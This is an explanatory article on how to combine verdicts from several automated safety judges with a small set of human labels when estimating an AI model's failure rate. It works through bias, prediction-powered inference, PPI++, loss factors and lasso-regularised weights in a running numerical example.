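# Combining several automated safety judges: can weaker judges make a safety estimate worse?

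## How is a failure rate estimated from many judge verdicts and a few human labels?

The failure rate of an AI model is the share of its outputs that are unsafe. If testers send a chatbot 1,000 requests for help with a crime and it complies with 50 of them, its failure rate on those requests is 5%. Developers check this rate before they release a model, and outside evaluators use it to compare models. Human reviewers set the standard for which outputs are unsafe, but they are slow and expensive, and a single test can produce tens of thousands of outputs. Testers therefore leave most of the labeling to a *judge*, a second language model or a smaller classifier that marks each output as safe or unsafe.

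Judges make mistakes, so evaluators check them against a few hundred human labels and often use several judges instead of one. Each extra judge adds some information, but whether it improves the estimate depends on how the evaluator calculates the failure rate from the verdicts. With some methods, a weak judge makes the estimate worse than it would be with no judge.

### Three ways to get a number

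In the usual set-up, K judges mark every one of N outputs, the *judged pool*. The evaluator asks people to mark n outputs drawn at random from the pool, the *labelled sample*. This sample is typically a few hundred outputs, while the pool has many thousands. Statisticians call a judge's verdict a surrogate label because it stands in for the human one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) poses essentially this problem for a single judge, with many verdicts, few human labels and an unknown failure rate.

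Suppose the tested model's true failure rate is 5%, which the evaluator does not know. The pool holds N = 10,000 outputs, and people label n = 300 of them. Judge A flags 80% of the unsafe outputs (its *sensitivity*) and marks 97% of the safe ones as safe (its *specificity*).

The cheapest estimate is the share of the pool that judge A flags. Of about 500 unsafe outputs, A flags 400 and misses 100. Of the 9,500 safe ones it wrongly flags 3%, which is 285. That makes 685 flags, a raw rate of 6.85%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general rule, which in the terms used here reads:

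raw rate = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

The raw rate equals the failure rate only if the judge is perfect or its misses and false alarms cancel out. A method's *bias* is its average result over many repetitions minus the true value. Judge A's raw rate has a bias of +1.85 percentage points, and a bigger pool does not reduce it.

A judge can also make the failure rate look too low. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a paper on safety training, checked its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, against human labels on 200 outputs. The two agreed on 186, or 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge passed an unsafe output as safe, and in the other it flagged a safe output as unsafe. The judge therefore counted 12 fewer unsafe outputs than the human labels did, which lowered the estimated failure rate by 6 percentage points.

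The second option is to ignore the judge and use the share of the 300 labelled outputs that people marked unsafe. This *label-only estimate* is unbiased if the evaluator drew the sample at random, but it varies from sample to sample. A sample of 300 contains 15 unsafe outputs on average, but one might contain 10 and the next 21. *Variance* measures this scatter as the average squared distance between an estimate and its long-run average. Its square root, the *standard error*, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the estimate. For the label-only estimate, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300), or about 1.26 percentage points.

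A 95% *confidence interval* is the range within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate. If it is valid, it contains the true value in about 95% of repetitions. Around an estimate of 5%, the label-only interval runs from roughly 2.5% to 7.5%. It is valid but too wide to distinguish a model that fails once in 40 outputs from one that fails three times as often. The raw judge rate, with 10,000 verdicts, has a standard error of only 0.25 percentage points. Its interval is much narrower, from about 6.4% to 7.3%, but excludes the true value.

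A judge can agree closely with humans and still give the wrong failure rate. Judge A gives the same verdict as a human on 96% of outputs. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.66, conventionally described as "substantial agreement". Yet the failure rate calculated from its raw verdicts is more than a third too high. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to measure how such errors affect comparisons. In one case with a kappa of 0.81, tests on uncorrected binary verdicts found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test.

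### The corrected estimate

The third option keeps the human labels as the base and uses the judge to adjust for the luck of the draw:

corrected estimate = human failure rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate in the pool − judge's rate in the sample)

The number w is the *weight*. It sets how far the judge's verdicts move the result.

Suppose people mark 18 of the 300 labelled outputs unsafe (6%) and judge A flags 24 of the same 300 (8%). Across the whole pool, judge A flags 6.85%. Its flag rate is 1.15 points higher in the sample than in the pool, so the sample probably has a higher rate of real failures too. The best weight for this judge is 0.573, so the evaluator subtracts 0.573 × 1.15 = 0.66 points from the 6% and reports 5.34%. Judge A's bias doesn't distort this estimate, because it affects both judge rates equally and cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other.

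The corrected estimate is unbiased, and the proof takes two lines. Let θ be the failure rate and p the rate at which the judge flags outputs, correctly or not.

- Over repeated random draws, the human rate in the sample averages θ.
- The judge's rate averages p in the pool and p in the sample, so the adjustment averages w × (p − p) = 0.

The total equals θ on average no matter how bad the judge is, even if it flags outputs by coin toss or gets most verdicts wrong. But the evaluator does need a random labelled sample, because otherwise the two judge rates can differ for reasons other than chance.

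The argument also assumes that the weight does not depend on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is exactly unbiased for any such weight, at any sample size. Evaluators usually compute the weight from the same labels, which introduces a small bias. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) shows that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only as 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of labels cuts the bias to about a quarter but only halves the standard error, so the bias soon becomes the smaller source of error.

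Several judges fit into the same formula. Shan, Dong and Zhao (2025), in *SADA*, a method for combining predictions of unknown quality, add one adjustment per judge, each with its own weight:

corrected estimate = human rate in the sample + w₁ × (judge 1's difference) + … + w_K × (judge K's difference)

Each difference averages zero, so the sum is still unbiased. The best weights depend on how each judge's verdicts vary with the human labels and with the other judges' verdicts, which keeps two near-identical judges from counting double. The evaluator has to estimate all K weights from the same n labels, which makes the failure-rate estimate less precise.

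### Prediction-powered inference

In machine learning, this method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), after the paper *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). The paper presents it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, in fields from protein research to ecology. The paper's version fixes the weight at 1, so the estimate is the judge's rate in the pool minus the judge's average error in the labelled sample. In the draw above, judge A's rate in the labelled sample was 2 points higher than the human labels' rate (8% against 6%), so the PPI estimate is 6.85 − 2 = 4.85%. This is closer to 5% than the earlier estimate of 5.34%, but over many draws PPI estimates vary more, with a standard error of 1.13 points.

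A weight of 1 is risky when failures are rare. The precision of PPI depends mainly on how much the judge's errors vary, while that of the label-only estimate depends on how much the human labels vary. When failures are rare, PPI is more precise roughly when the judge makes fewer errors than there are real failures. Judge A makes 385 errors in the pool (100 misses and 285 false alarms) against 500 real failures, so PPI is slightly more precise. A judge that catches the same 80% of failures but clears 95% of safe outputs instead of 97% makes 575 errors. PPI's standard error then rises to 1.36 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone, even though the estimate is still unbiased.

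*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by estimating the weight from the data. A weight of 0 gives the label-only estimate, a weight of 1 gives PPI, and the best weight minimises the variance of the estimate. When the labelled sample is part of the pool, the best weight is the covariance of human labels and verdicts (a measure of how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the verdicts, which is the slope of an ordinary regression of labels on verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, a derivation by Chen and colleagues implies that this slope equals the share of flagged outputs that are truly unsafe minus the share of cleared outputs that are truly unsafe. For judge A, these shares are 400/685 (58.4%) and 100/9,315 (1.1%), and their difference is the 0.573 used above. Papers that compare the labelled sample with only the *unlabelled* part of the pool multiply this weight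 by (N − n)/N, here 0.97, and get the same estimate.

With the best weight, judge A lowers the standard error to about 0.95 points. The judge with 95% specificity, which was harmful at a weight of 1, now helps too, lowering it to 1.03 points. In simulations by Angelopoulos and colleagues, with 10,000 unlabelled cases and predictions of varying noisiness, the tuned version behaved like PPI when predictions were accurate, behaved like the label-only estimate when they were poor, and beat both in between. Their theory shows that it beats the label-only estimate whenever the predictions are at all informative, but this result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as the samples grow without limit. *No Free Lunch* (2025) observes that analysis of this whole family of estimators has often stopped at asymptotic results. An evaluator with 300 labels and 15 failures is some way from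 that limit.

Survey statisticians already knew these methods. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the PPI estimate of an average is algebraically identical to the "difference estimator" that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976, and that PPI++ is what survey researchers call the generalised regression estimator. Simulation specialists use the same method under the name "control variates". They scale a quantity with a known average and subtract it from a noisier quantity that moves with it, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) derives PPI++ in that form. Survey statisticians usually want the failure rate of this particular pool, while the machine-learning papers want the rate of the process that generated it. With 300 labels from 10,000 outputs, the choice hardly matters, because the label-only standard error is 1.24 percentage points for the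 pool and 1.26 for the process.

### How much a judge is worth

The gain from a well-weighted judge depends on its *correlation* with the human labels. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Coding unsafe as 1 and safe as 0, judge A's verdicts have a correlation of about 0.66 with the human labels, and the square of that is 0.44. Arawjo gives a formula, writing ρ for the correlation, that converts this into an effective number of human labels:

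effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

For judge A this is 300 / (1 − 0.44 × 0.97), or about 525, so 300 human labels give the precision of about 525. The 95% interval around an estimate of 5% narrows from 2.5–7.5% to about 3.1–6.9%. Once the pool is large, the quality of the judge limits the precision, so more outputs would add very little. A pool of 100,000 would raise the figure only to about 536.

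Accuracy is a poor guide when failures are rare, which is why the figure of 525 may look low for a judge that is right 96% of the time. A judge that cleared every output unread would be right 95% of the time here, but its verdicts would have no correlation with the human labels. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, where the average gain was equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many labels. Arawjo advises dropping a judge below 0.2, because the worst case at that level gained only 6%. Judge A's squared correlation is slightly above 0.4.

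Older automatic metrics did worse. Chaganty and colleagues combined human ratings with metrics that scored summaries and answers by their similarity to a reference text. In one comparison, the metric's correlation with human judgment on individual answers was only 0.31, and across their tasks the method saved 7–13% of the labelling cost. They also proved that no other unbiased estimator using the same metric could guarantee a lower variance, so the savings were limited by the metric itself and by disagreement among the human raters.

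The evaluator can instead use the labelled sample to estimate judge A's sensitivity and specificity, then solve the raw-rate formula for the failure rate. With the true values, this gives (0.0685 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.05, the correct failure rate. Rogan and Gladen proposed this calculation in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it to correct for imperfect medical tests. It is unreliable when failures are rare, because a sample of 300 contains only about 15 unsafe outputs from which to estimate sensitivity. The method also makes no direct use of the failure rate in the labelled sample. The large-sample formula in Chen and colleagues gives a standard error of about 1.45 percentage points for judge A, which is larger than the standard error from using the labels alone.

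| Method, with judge A and 300 labels | Long-run average | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rate | 6.85% | 0.25 points | none, because of the bias |
| Label-only estimate | 5% | 1.26 points | 300 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 5% | 1.45 points | 225 |
| Corrected estimate, weight 1 (PPI) | 5% | 1.13 points | 371 |
| Corrected estimate, best weight (the target of PPI++) | 5% | 0.95 points | 525 |

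Chen and colleagues also prove that for yes-or-no verdicts from one judge, no standard method can beat the best-weighted estimate in large samples. They then compared the methods using human votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They had three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and treated a random tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals around the raw judge rate never contained the true value in three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

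The correction removed the judges' bias, but there is no sign that the judges made those PPI++ intervals more precise. By the textbook formula, 41 to 49 human votes with no judge would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points. Both judges were weak on this task, and in three of the six combinations they did little better than guessing.

### What a majority vote leaves out

An evaluator with several judges could also let them vote and report the share of outputs that most of them flag. The majority vote is itself a verdict with its own sensitivity and specificity, so the share of outputs voted unsafe follows the same formula as judge A's raw rate. Its bias may be smaller or larger than a single judge's. The evaluator can't tell which from the votes alone, because a unanimous vote to clear an output is the same whether the output is safe or unsafe. In a demonstration by Arawjo, researchers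 pool several judges and confirm "substantial agreement" with human raters on a random subset, yet still get a highly significant result that is entirely false. They use the human labels only to validate the judges and run the final analysis on the judges' scores.

A panel's vote can still be useful as an input. The evaluator can treat the vote as a single judge, take the difference between the failure rates it gives for the pool and for the labelled sample, and use a weighted version of that difference to adjust the estimate from the human labels. The human labels then determine the average of the estimate, and the vote affects only its precision. Without that step, the estimate uses no human labels, however many judges vote.

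## How can adding a weak judge make the estimate worse?

A weak judge can make a failure-rate estimate worse in two ways. First, the evaluator may give the judge's verdicts too much weight, so that the judge's mistakes add more scatter to the estimate than its information removes. This can do great harm, but choosing a better weight removes the harm. Second, the evaluator may estimate the right weight inaccurately from the labelled sample, because a few hundred labels allow only a rough estimate. These errors usually do little harm with one judge, but they accumulate as more judges are added.

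Judge B, a second judge for the running example, is weak enough to show both problems. It flags 60% of unsafe outputs and clears 80% of safe ones. In the pool of 10,000 outputs with a true failure rate of 5%, B flags 300 of the 500 unsafe outputs and 1,900 of the 9,500 safe ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct. Its verdicts correlate with the human labels at 0.21, compared with 0.66 for judge A.

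### Too much weight

At a weight of 1, as in the original PPI, judge B nearly doubles the standard error, from 1.26 percentage points with human labels alone to 2.43. The 95% interval around an estimate of 5% then runs from about 0.2% to 9.8%. With judge B added, the 300 human labels give about the same precision as 80 human labels alone.

The estimate is still unbiased, and the extra scatter comes mostly from false alarms. B wrongly flags a fifth of all safe outputs, so its number of flags in a sample of 300 typically varies by about seven either way, or 2.3 percentage points. With a weight of 1, all of that chance variation carries over to the estimated failure rate.

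The formula for the corrected estimate also shows how much weight is too much. For one judge with weight w, the change in variance compared with the label-only estimate is proportional to

w² × (variance of the verdicts) − 2w × (covariance of the verdicts with the human labels)

This expression is zero at w = 0, reaches its lowest point at the best weight and returns to zero at twice the best weight. Any larger weight makes the estimate worse. Judge A's best weight is 0.573, so any weight up to 1.15 helps, and PPI's weight of 1 is slightly below that limit. Judge B's best weight is 0.11, so any weight above 0.22 makes the estimate worse.

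Averaging the judges can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the evaluator averages the verdicts of A and B, so that each output scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and uses this score at a weight of 1. If the judges' errors are independent given the true label, the standard error is 1.39 points, compared with 1.13 for judge A alone at a weight of 1 and 1.26 for the human labels alone. Adding B makes the estimate less precise than using no judge at all, because the average gives B a weight of 0.5.

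### With known weights, no judge can hurt

Shan and colleagues give the best weights for any number of judges. In matrix notation,

w = V⁻¹c

Here V is the K × K table of the judges' variances and their covariances with one another, and c lists each judge's covariance with the human labels. As with the single weight earlier, this form treats the labelled sample as part of the pool. For two judges, the formula amounts to a pair of equations:

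- w_A × variance of A + w_B × covariance of A and B = covariance of A with the human labels
- w_A × covariance of A and B + w_B × variance of B = covariance of B with the human labels

If A and B err independently given the truth, the numbers are:

- 0.0638 w_A + 0.0146 w_B = 0.0366
- 0.0146 w_A + 0.1716 w_B = 0.0190

The solution is w_A = 0.559 and w_B = 0.063. B's weight is slightly more than half what it would be if B were the only judge, because A already catches many of the failures that B catches. With these weights, adding B to A lowers the standard error from 0.95 points to 0.94, about as much as 13 more human labels would.

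That gain is small, but with the best weights it cannot be negative, because an evaluator who adds B can always set its weight to zero and return to the estimate from A alone. The same is true for any number of judges of any quality. *CV4Quantum* (2025), which uses control variates in calculations on quantum computers, makes this point but adds that in practice the weights are estimated from limited data, so adding more and more controls eventually leads to badly estimated weights and a worse result. The paper recommends balancing the benefit of more controls against the error in their weights, but gives no rule for doing so.

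Shan and colleagues make the less guarded claim that their method "never performs worse than using the labeled data alone", whatever the quality of the judges. The theorem behind this claim is asymptotic. It assumes that the estimated weights converge on the best ones as the labelled sample grows, and it gives the error of the safety estimate only "up to a negligible term", which contains the error added by estimating the weights.

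Their experiments are not a hard test of the promise either. A simulation with 60 labelled cases used two predictors and made one better as the other got worse, so together they always explained at least two-thirds of the variation in the true labels. A test on wine ratings combined three language models and used at least 600 labels. The combined method beat the label-only estimate in both tests, as expected with so few weights and at least one good predictor.

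### The price of estimating one weight

*No Free Lunch* works out what happens before the sample grows large. It analyses PPI++ with one judge and a very large pool. To keep the estimate unbiased, the evaluator splits the labelled sample into halves, estimates the weight on one half, applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This procedure is known as *cross-fitting*. The variance of the result is exactly

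label-only variance − gain + loss + overlap term

The gain and the loss have the same denominator:

- gain = (covariance of verdicts and human labels)² / (n × variance of the verdicts)
- loss = (average squared error in the estimated covariance) / (n × variance of the verdicts)

The overlap term arises because each half is used to estimate both a weight and the failure rate. This term is never negative, so if the typical error in the estimated covariance is larger than the covariance itself, adding the judge makes the estimate worse than one based on the human labels alone.

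The formula also shows why the loss doesn't appear in asymptotic theory. The gain shrinks as 1/n, while the loss shrinks as 1/n² because the squared error in the covariance shrinks as 1/n and is then divided by n again. Doubling the number of labels therefore halves the gain but cuts the loss to about a quarter. With enough labels the loss is negligible, so an analysis that keeps only the largest terms shows an improvement with no downside. But evaluators turn to judges because they have few labels, and the loss matters most when labels are few.

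Adding a judge that flags outputs by coin toss makes the estimate noisier without adding any information. The judge's best weight is zero, which would leave the label-only estimate unchanged. But in any real sample, its flags will match the human labels slightly more or less often than chance, so the estimated weight is never quite zero. The evaluator then adjusts the estimated failure rate by a small random amount. With cross-fitting, this multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. The increase is 11% with 20 labels, 4% with 50 and 0.7% with 300.

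An informative judge improves the estimate only if its correlation with the human labels is high enough to outweigh the error from estimating its weight. *No Free Lunch* gives the threshold for Gaussian data, where labels and verdicts follow bell curves. If the evaluator uses all n labelled examples both to set the weight and to compute the estimate, PPI++ beats the label-only estimate only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With cross-fitting, the threshold is 1/√(n/2 − 2), because each weight comes from only half the labels.

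| Human labels | Minimum correlation, whole sample | Minimum correlation, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Judge B, whose correlation is 0.21, easily clears these thresholds at 300 labels. At 50 labels with cross-fitting it barely meets the threshold, and at 20 it makes the estimate worse. The size of the pool hardly matters. In the Gaussian case, using a pool of 10,000 outputs rather than an unlimited one raises the threshold by about as much as losing a quarter of one label.

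### Intervals that hide the damage

An evaluator cannot see this harm in the output of PPI++. The usual confidence interval calculation treats the estimated weight as if it were fixed in advance. The estimated variance is then the label-only variance minus a squared quantity, so the interval is always narrower than the label-only interval. Even a judge that answers at random narrows the interval, although it increases the true scatter of the estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their PPI++ intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but with few labels some of that improvement is false.

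*No Free Lunch* tested this on data from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structure. The paper simulated 50,000 draws of small labelled samples to estimate the average of a yes-or-no property. AlphaFold's predictions were good, with a correlation of 0.81. Yet with 20 labels, nominal 95% intervals from the whole-sample version of PPI++ contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitted intervals were wider and had better coverage. When the paper added noise to the predictions until the correlation fell to 0.48, cross-fitted intervals matched the coverage of label-only intervals, but whole-sample intervals still fell short.

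In the same tests, the whole-sample estimates were usually closer to the truth than the cross-fitted ones, because they used all the labels to set the weight. An evaluator who wants the best single number might therefore prefer the whole-sample estimate, but one who has to show that a failure rate is below some limit needs an interval that contains the true rate as often as its stated confidence level.

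### From one judge to a panel

Simulation specialists worked out the cost of several weights decades ago. Szechtman (2003), in *Control Variates Techniques for Monte Carlo Simulation*, credits the result to Lavenberg and Welch, who published it in 1981. If the human labels and the K judges' verdicts are jointly Gaussian and the pool is very large, then

variance of the corrected estimate / variance of the label-only estimate = (n − 2)/(n − K − 2) × (1 − R²)

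R² is the share of the variation in the human labels explained by the best weighted combination of verdicts. It is 0.441 for judge A alone and 0.455 for A and B together. Adding a judge can only raise R², which lowers the second part of the formula. But adding a judge also raises the first part, which Szechtman calls the *loss factor*. The table gives the loss factor for panels of different sizes.

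| Judges (K) | n = 50 | n = 150 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.021 | 1.007 | 1.003 |
| 2 | 1.043 | 1.014 | 1.007 |
| 5 | 1.116 | 1.035 | 1.017 |
| 10 | 1.263 | 1.072 | 1.035 |
| 20 | 1.714 | 1.156 | 1.072 |

The variance penalty for using ten judges is 3.5% with 300 labels, which adds less than 2% to the standard error, and 26% with 50 labels. The panel as a whole improves on the human labels alone as long as R² exceeds K/(n − 2), which for ten judges is 3.4% with 300 labels and 21% with 50.

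One good judge can therefore offset the harm from many useless ones. Judge A alone has an R² of 44%. By this formula, an evaluator with 50 labels would have to add 21 coin-tossing judges to A before the result was worse than using no judges, and an evaluator with 300 labels would have to add 131. More often, extra judges reduce the gain from the good one without eliminating it. With 50 labels, A alone cuts the variance by 43%, but A with nine coin-tossing judges cuts it by only 29%.

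To decide whether one more judge is worth adding, the evaluator needs to know what it contributes beyond the judges already in use. The *partial correlation* measures this. It is the correlation between a new judge's verdicts and the human labels after subtracting from both whatever the existing judges' verdicts can predict. Write r for the partial correlation and K for the number of judges already in use. The new judge has two effects:

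- It multiplies the unexplained share, 1 − R², by 1 − r².
- It multiplies the loss factor by (n − K − 2)/(n − K − 3).

The judge helps if the product of these two numbers is less than 1, which simplifies to

r² > 1/(n − K − 2)

With no judges in use (K = 0), this is the threshold of 1/√(n − 2) from *No Free Lunch*.

Judge B's squared correlation with the human labels is 0.044. Once judge A is in the panel, B's squared partial correlation is 0.025 if the two judges err independently given the truth. By the rule, n − 3 must then exceed about 40, so adding B reduces the variance only with about 43 labels or more. With 30 labels, the variance is 57.9% of the label-only variance using A alone and 58.6% using both judges. With 300 labels, it is 56.1% using A alone and 54.8% using both. A judge that shares A's errors has a smaller partial correlation and needs more labels, and an exact copy of A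 adds nothing at any sample size.

The rule depends on partial correlations that the evaluator must estimate from the labelled sample, and these estimates tend to overstate how much each new judge helps. If ten judges give random verdicts on 50 labelled outputs, the best-fitting combination of their verdicts will still seem to account for about 20% of the variation in the human labels. An interval that doesn't correct for this implies a variance 20% below that of the label-only estimate, when by the Gaussian formula it is 26% above. For Gaussian data, Szechtman gives an interval with exact coverage, which widens as K rises because it counts one fewer label for each extra weight.

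With very few samples, a second judge can appear to make an estimate more precise when it should be expected to make it less precise. In *Selection of Control Variates for Variance Reduction in a Multiresponse Simulation*, Caris and Janssens simulated a packing business seven times and used control variates, which play the part of judges, to reduce the variance of their results. They scored each option by its expected remaining variance, including the loss factor, where 1 means no improvement. The best single control scored 0.85 and the best pair 0.88, so adding a second control was expected to make the estimate slightly worse. But the variance measured on the same seven runs used to set the weights was 60% of its original level with one control and only 33% with two. In their other simulation, of a factory with unreliable machines, the best single control scored 1.14 and the best pair 1.63,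 so by this measure using no controls would have been better.

Caris and Janssens conclude that the number of controls should stay low when the sample is small. Rubinstein and Marcus had reached a similar view in *Efficiency of Multivariate Control Variates in Monte Carlo Simulation* (1985). They derived the best number of controls under particular assumptions about how the controls vary together, and a relatively small number gave good results in their numerical tests.

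### Rare failures raise the price

The Gaussian formulas are only a guide for safety evaluations, because verdicts and labels are yes-or-no and most of them are "safe". In a sample with few unsafe outputs, the estimated covariance depends heavily on how many happened to be drawn and whether the judge flagged them. The exact formula in *No Free Lunch* covers yes-or-no data for one judge. The table below applies it to judges A and B at a failure rate of 5%, with cross-fitting and a very large pool.

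| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed to break even, Gaussian formula | 9 | 50 |
| Labels needed to break even, exact formula | 70 | 102 |
| Share of the gain lost with 300 labels, Gaussian formula | 2% | 16% |
| Share of the gain lost with 300 labels, exact formula | 23% | 33% |

The Gaussian formula predicts that Judge A, a good judge, will help from about nine labels onwards. But nine labelled outputs include fewer than 0.5 unsafe ones on average, and even 70 include only three or four. With 300 labels, both judges help, but noticeably less than the formula predicts.

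In the AlphaFold test, too, the predictions needed more labels than expected before they helped. With a correlation of 0.81, they should have started to help at about four labels with the whole sample and about seven with cross-fitting. In the simulations, they started to help at 10 and 20 labels, respectively. The figure of 43 labels for adding judge B to judge A is therefore probably too low when only one output in twenty is unsafe.

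Rare failures also make the small bias of the whole-sample version easier to see. *No Free Lunch* gives its exact size for an evaluator who takes the variance of the verdicts from the pool. For yes-or-no verdicts, the formula reduces to

bias = −(best weight) × (1 − 2 × judge's flag rate) / n

With judge A and 300 labels, the estimate averages 0.16 percentage points below the true failure rate of 5%. With 50 labels, it averages 1 percentage point below. The bias is downward, making the tested model look safer than it is, for any judge that flags fewer than half the outputs and correlates positively with the human labels. Most safety judges meet both conditions. The bias arises because a sample with unusually many flags also tends to produce too high a weight, so the evaluator subtracts too much. A sample with few flags tends to produce too low a weight, so the upward correction is too small.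 Cross-fitting removes this bias.

In simulation, a standard way to make data more nearly Gaussian is to divide them into batches and use the batch averages. Szechtman shows that the loss factor then depends on the number of batches instead of the number of observations. If an evaluator divided 300 labels into 20 batches of 15, the loss factor for five judges would rise from 1.02 to 1.38. The batch averages would still be far from Gaussian, because a batch of 15 outputs contains less than one failure on average.

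### When each judge needs many weights

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate-Powered Inference*, study a more general problem in which each judge can bring many weights. They divide the corrected estimate into parts, which in the terms used here are

label-only estimate + (best weights × differences) + (errors in the weights × differences)

Each "difference" is the gap between a judge's result in the pool and its result in the labelled sample. The first two parts make up the ideal corrected estimate, whose error is of order 1/√n. The third part is the error added by estimating the weights. Each weight is off by an amount of order 1/√n and multiplies a difference of the same order, so each product is of order 1/n. With q differences, the added error can grow as q/n.

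The damage therefore becomes comparable to the estimate's ordinary error when q reaches about √n, which is 17 for 300 labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that if q grows faster than √n, the corrected estimate eventually does worse than one based on the human labels alone.

This limit is more pessimistic than the loss factor suggests. For 17 judges and 300 labels, the Gaussian formula gives only 6% extra variance. The two results differ because the products can be positive or negative. In the Gaussian case they partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √q/n. The q/n rate allows for all of them having the same sign. When failures are rare, the products are likely to align to some extent, because the bias described above is downward for nearly every judge.

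For a single failure rate, each judge adds one difference, so q = K, and with three or five judges q stays far below √n. To learn what makes failures more likely, the evaluator might instead fit a regression with d coefficients that relates failure to the language, length and topic of the request. The evaluator fits the same regression to each judge's verdicts, once in the pool and once in the labelled sample, so each judge adds d differences and q = K × d.

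Chen, Wang and colleagues simulated this case with 11 coefficients, 4,500 cases and about 150 labels. Around 20% of the true labels were positive. They varied the panel from 2 judges to 10. The best judge had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, each further judge was 5 percentage points worse on both, and the last one guessed at random. With 10 judges, the number of weights, q, was 110. As a rough guide, the Gaussian loss factor for 110 weights and 150 labels is 3.9, so the judges would have to account for about three-quarters of the variation just to match the precision of using the labels alone.

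Adding judges reduced the average error of the coefficients at first, but the error rose again as the panel grew, because estimating the extra weights added more error than the weaker judges' information removed. With eight judges, the method was also the least likely of those compared to detect the features that affected the outcome. A version with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero had the lowest error for every panel of four or more judges, even though one judge in each panel gave random answers.

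## How does regularisation limit the damage?

*Regularisation* makes the estimated weights smaller or simpler than they would be if fitted to the labelled sample alone. Setting every weight to zero gives the label-only estimate, so pulling the weights towards zero reduces noise but uses less of the judges' information. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the weights do not depend on the labels they adjust.

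### A weight that is too small costs little

Using a fraction k of the best weight keeps 1 − (1 − k)² of the reduction in variance, so half the best weight keeps three-quarters of it. For judge A, halving the weight from 0.573 to 0.287 raises the standard error only from 0.95 to 1.04 percentage points, compared with 1.26 for the human labels alone.

A noisy weight can do far more damage. Suppose the evaluator estimates the weight from one set of labels and the failure rate from another, and let r be the typical error in the weight as a multiple of the best weight. The noise then cancels a share r² of the variance reduction that the best weight would give. Multiplying the estimated weight by 1/(1 + r²) gives the lowest variance and keeps a share 1/(1 + r²) of that reduction.

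| Typical error in the weight | Gain kept without shrinkage | Best multiplier | Gain kept with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the best weight | 75% | 0.8 | 80% |
| Equal to the best weight | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Twice the best weight | −300% | 0.2 | 20% |

With the right multiplier, an informative judge always helps, however noisy its weight. But the right multiplier depends on how well the judge's verdicts match the human labels, which the evaluator is trying to find out. The usual solution is *cross-validation*. The evaluator sets aside part of the labelled sample, fits the weights to the rest under several strengths of penalty, and keeps the strength whose weights best predict the labels that were set aside.

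Rare failures make this unreliable. If the failure rate is 5% and the evaluator divides 300 labels into five parts, each part contains three unsafe outputs on average. In about one sample in five, at least one part contains none.

### SPI+ and the lasso

SPI+ is the penalised method that had the lowest error for panels of four or more judges in the simulation by Chen, Wang and colleagues. It works for a single failure rate or for a regression, in four steps:

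1. Fit the regression to the human labels in the labelled sample. For a single failure rate, this is just the label-only estimate.
2. Fit the same regression to each judge's verdicts twice, once in the labelled sample and once in the pool, and take the difference between the two results.
3. For each labelled output, calculate how far it pulls the result from the human labels and how far it pulls each judge's result. For a single failure rate, these pulls are the human label minus the failure rate and the verdict minus the judge's flag rate. Regress the human pulls on the judges' pulls, with a penalty on the slopes. The slopes are the weights.
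4. Multiply each difference by its weight and use the total to adjust the label-only estimate.

Without a penalty, step 3 gives the ordinary best-fitting weights, with all their noise. The *lasso* penalty instead chooses the weights that minimise

½ × average squared prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_K|)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With one judge whose verdicts have a positive covariance with the human labels, the solution is

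w = (covariance − λ) / variance of the verdicts

The lasso sets a judge's weight to exactly zero if the judge's covariance with the human labels is smaller than λ. Suppose λ is 0.01. Judge A's covariance is 0.0366, so its weight falls from 0.573 to 0.417. A coin-tossing judge has a true covariance of zero, and with 300 labels the estimated covariance is typically off by about 0.006, so the lasso gives it a weight of zero in about 89% of samples.

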